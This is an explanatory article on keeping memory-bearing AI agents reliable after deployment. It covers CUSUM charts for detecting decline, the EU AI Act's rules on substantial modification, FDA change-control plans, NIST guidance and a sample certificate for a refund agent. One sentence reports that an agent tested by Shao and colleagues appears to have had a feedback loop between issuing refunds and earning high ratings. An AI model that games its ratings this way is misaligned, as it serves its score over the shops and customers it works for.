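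Some changes in the table happen gradually. A team can schedule a new prompt, but a memory grows past the largest tested size without anyone scheduling it, perhaps months earlier at one shop than at others. The agent's software can compare each memory's size and age with the tested limits and alert the operator in time to run the probes.

### Detecting a decline between tests

A list of triggers works only for changes that the company knows about. Bhardwaj imagines a customer-support agent that routes 93% of tickets correctly on Monday. By Wednesday the provider has silently updated the model, and the figure is 71%. The company finds out from complaints. Running a few probes on a schedule would catch this sooner, but the results also vary by chance, so the company needs a rule for when to investigate.

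A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, is one such rule. For an agent whose pass rate should be 0.90 and for which 0.80 would be a serious decline, it could work like this:

- the score starts at 0;
- each failure adds 6 and each pass subtracts 1, but the score never falls below 0;
- the chart raises an alarm when the score reaches a chosen level, say 36.

The weights come from the sequential acceptance test for the same two rates, in which one failure cancels about six passes. The floor at 0 makes the chart suitable for monitoring. Without it, good results in the summer could offset failures in the autumn and delay the detection of a decline.

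The alarm level sets the balance between false alarms and delay. The table gives the average number of runs before an alarm, assuming the score starts at 0 and the runs are independent.

| True pass rate | Alarm at 24 | Alarm at 36 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 (no decline) | 430 | 1,900 |
| 0.87 | 160 | 380 |
| 0.80 | 46 | 75 |

At 40 runs a week, an alarm level of 36 gives a false alarm about every 11 months and detects a fall to 80% in just under two weeks. Lowering the level to 24 shortens the delay to just over a week but gives a false alarm about every 11 weeks. At the higher level, a slight decline to 87% takes nearly ten weeks to detect. A drop to 71%, as in Bhardwaj's example, would take about 35 runs to detect. Pan and colleagues advise choosing a monitoring method based on the consequences of false alarms and late detection. For a refund agent, a false alarm takes an afternoon to investigate,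 so the lower level may well be worth using.

The team can learn more from an alarm by keeping two charts, one for runs with copies of the agent's current memory and one for runs with an old reference snapshot in a frozen environment. If both decline, the likely cause is the model or the software around it. If only the chart for the current memory declines, the memory is the first place to look. Both charts should exclude runs that meet the team's written definition of an infrastructure fault.

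Real cases provide further evidence if the team counts all the cases the agent handled as well as its failures. Twelve wrong refunds in December are no worse than six in November if the agent handled twice as many requests. Pan and colleagues show a related problem in California records of each time a test driver reported that a self-driving car had left autonomous mode. Waymo's rate of these events per mile seemed to fall by about 2% a month over two years. But the monthly counts varied about twice as much as they would if the events were independent, and after allowing for this the trend was indistinguishable from zero. Cruise's decline of about 7% a month remained clear. Wrong refunds can also cluster, for example after a policy change, so they may need the same adjustment.

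Rabanser and colleagues suggest requiring minimum scores for consistency and predictability before a customer-service agent leaves its pilot stage. They warn that such scores should complement human oversight and incident monitoring, not replace them.

### EU rules for systems that change

The EU's AI Act includes rules on when a changed system needs a new assessment. Its strictest rules cover "high-risk" systems, including many used in employment, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. These rules would cover an agent that ranks job applicants, but probably not an ordinary refund agent.

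Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, a high-risk system that has already passed its assessment needs a new one after a "substantial modification". For systems that continue to learn in use, changes to the system and its performance don't count as substantial if the provider determined them at the initial assessment and included them in the technical documentation. The Commission's *Recital 128* describes this learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out".

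The European Commission's *Annex IV* requires the documentation to state the system's version and how it relates to earlier versions. The documentation must also describe in detail the predetermined changes and the technical means of keeping the system compliant, according to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The next point, in Better Regulation's copy, requires test logs and reports that the responsible people have dated and signed, including reports on those changes.

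Article 15, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, also requires developers to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence the system's later inputs. This duty closely fits agents with memory. The agent Shao and colleagues tested appears to have had such a feedback loop between refunds and high ratings.

Neither Article 43 nor Recital 128 mentions agent memory. An agent that reads its own notes and then handles the next case differently seems to be adapting how it carries out its function, even though its model stays the same. If so, a provider could describe in advance how the memory will grow, with a maximum size, a rule for summarising and a minimum pass rate. But the text is unclear, and a regulator might apply the exception only to systems that retrain their models.

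CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) examines which changes to an AI system might count as substantial. CERRE is a Brussels research centre, and Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported or contributed to the series, although the author alone is responsible for the paper. The paper proposes that official guidance list the kinds of change that may affect compliance, such as retraining the model, adding tools or data sources, revising system prompts and reconfiguring safeguards. The proposed list doesn't name memory. The paper also leaves open whether replacing the underlying model with a newer one is substantial, because the answer may depend on what the initial assessment anticipated. A provider whose initial assessment is broad will have fewer changes to reassess later.

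One of CERRE's examples shows a gap in any rule that covers each AI system separately. A hospital uses one AI system to estimate the risk of surgery. Two others use that estimate, one to advise on anaesthesia and the other to set alarms on the ward. The first system's provider recalibrates it under a plan declared in advance, so the update is probably not a substantial modification. But the ward system now receives risk scores unlike those in its own tests, and may perform worse although nobody has changed it. A refund agent that reads notes from a sorting agent could be affected in the same way, so an update to the sorting agent should trigger new tests of both.

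An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the main high-risk duties. According to the text on EUR-Lex, the classification rules and requirements apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the listed areas of use, such as employment, and from 2 August 2028 to those covered by EU product-safety laws. The postponement doesn't name the part of the Act that contains Article 43, but an assessment has little to check until the requirements apply. Most systems already on the market by then are covered only if their design later changes significantly. The Commission must also publish guidance on monitoring plans, with a template, by 2 September 2027. The amendment's list for the bodies that carry out assessments includes "Agentic AI" in a category of emerging technologies, but it doesn't mention memory either.

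### US medical devices and NIST's guidance

The US Food and Drug Administration has a comparable arrangement for medical devices, called a predetermined change control plan. When a manufacturer applies to market a device, it submits a plan that describes the changes it intends to make, how it will test and introduce each one, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. If the agency authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application each time.

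The arrangement has no legal effect outside medicine, but its structure would suit an agent. The plan has to specify changes in advance, though, and nobody can list what an agent will store next month. A plan for memory would therefore have to set limits on its size, age and sources, and specify the tests the agent must pass as it approaches those limits.

NIST's voluntary guidance concerns the evaluation itself. It distinguishes a benchmark from the wider universe of similar questions. The same distinction applies to memories, so a tester should state whether a margin of error is for the 20 tested memories or for all 800 shops. Pan and colleagues also describe a four-stage NIST draft in which evaluators set objectives, build tests for the context, take measurements and question the evidence. They consider NIST's risk-management framework a useful starting point that others can extend to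 autonomous and self-changing systems.

### A model certificate

The following certificate is for the company's hypothetical refund agent. Its headings draw on Mustahsan and colleagues' "evaluation card", which records the details of a test, and on the "reliability case" that Pan and colleagues recommend writing before giving a system more autonomy.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Agent | Refund agent, release 7.2; identifiers and fingerprints for the model, prompts, tools, scaffold and memory software |
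| Claims | 1. The average rate of correct decisions across the 800 shops is at least 0.90. 2. Fewer than 5% of shops have a memory at which the agent is correct 40% of the time or less. |
| Success | Correct decision and amount in the final database; grader version 8, checked against people's verdicts |
| Tested states | Memories of 62 shops, chosen at random on 2 November 2026, with 40 to 5,200 cases each |
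| Runs | 620, ten per shop; a new seed and a fresh copy of the memory each time; requests chosen at random from the shop's last month |
| Result | 586 passes, an average of 0.945; intraclass correlation 0.03; lowest shop 7 out of 10 |
| Confidence | 95% for each claim separately; interval for the average 0.92 to 0.97 |
| Exclusions | Shops that joined later; refunds over $200; larger memories; deliberate attempts to manipulate the agent; the rate of payments to unverified accounts |
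| Monitoring | 40 probes a week on the current memories and 40 on a reference snapshot; alarm at 36 |
| Expiry | 28 February 2027, or earlier if a listed component changes, the company migrates or compacts the memories, or an investigation confirms a decline; for a single shop, when its memory exceeds 5,200 cases |
| Responsible person | Name, signature, date and location of the full records |

The company has to use judgement to set the expiry date, since no formula can predict when the next unannounced change will happen. It could base the date on how quickly memories grow and how often its provider has changed the model. An alarm may be false, so after one the company could suspend the certificate while it repeats the test.

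The exclusion for unverified accounts still makes sense even if the tester also made 310 attempts with such accounts, five at each memory, and saw no payment. By the zero-failure rule, those runs support a limit of 1% only for the average over the 62 tested memories. If 3% of all shops had a memory that always led the agent to pay, a random choice of 62 shops would include none of them about one time in seven, so the limit that the test supports for all 800 shops is nearly 5%. Lowering it to 1% would require clean results from about 250 shops. A payment service that refuses unverified accounts, whatever the agent requests, would be easier and safer.
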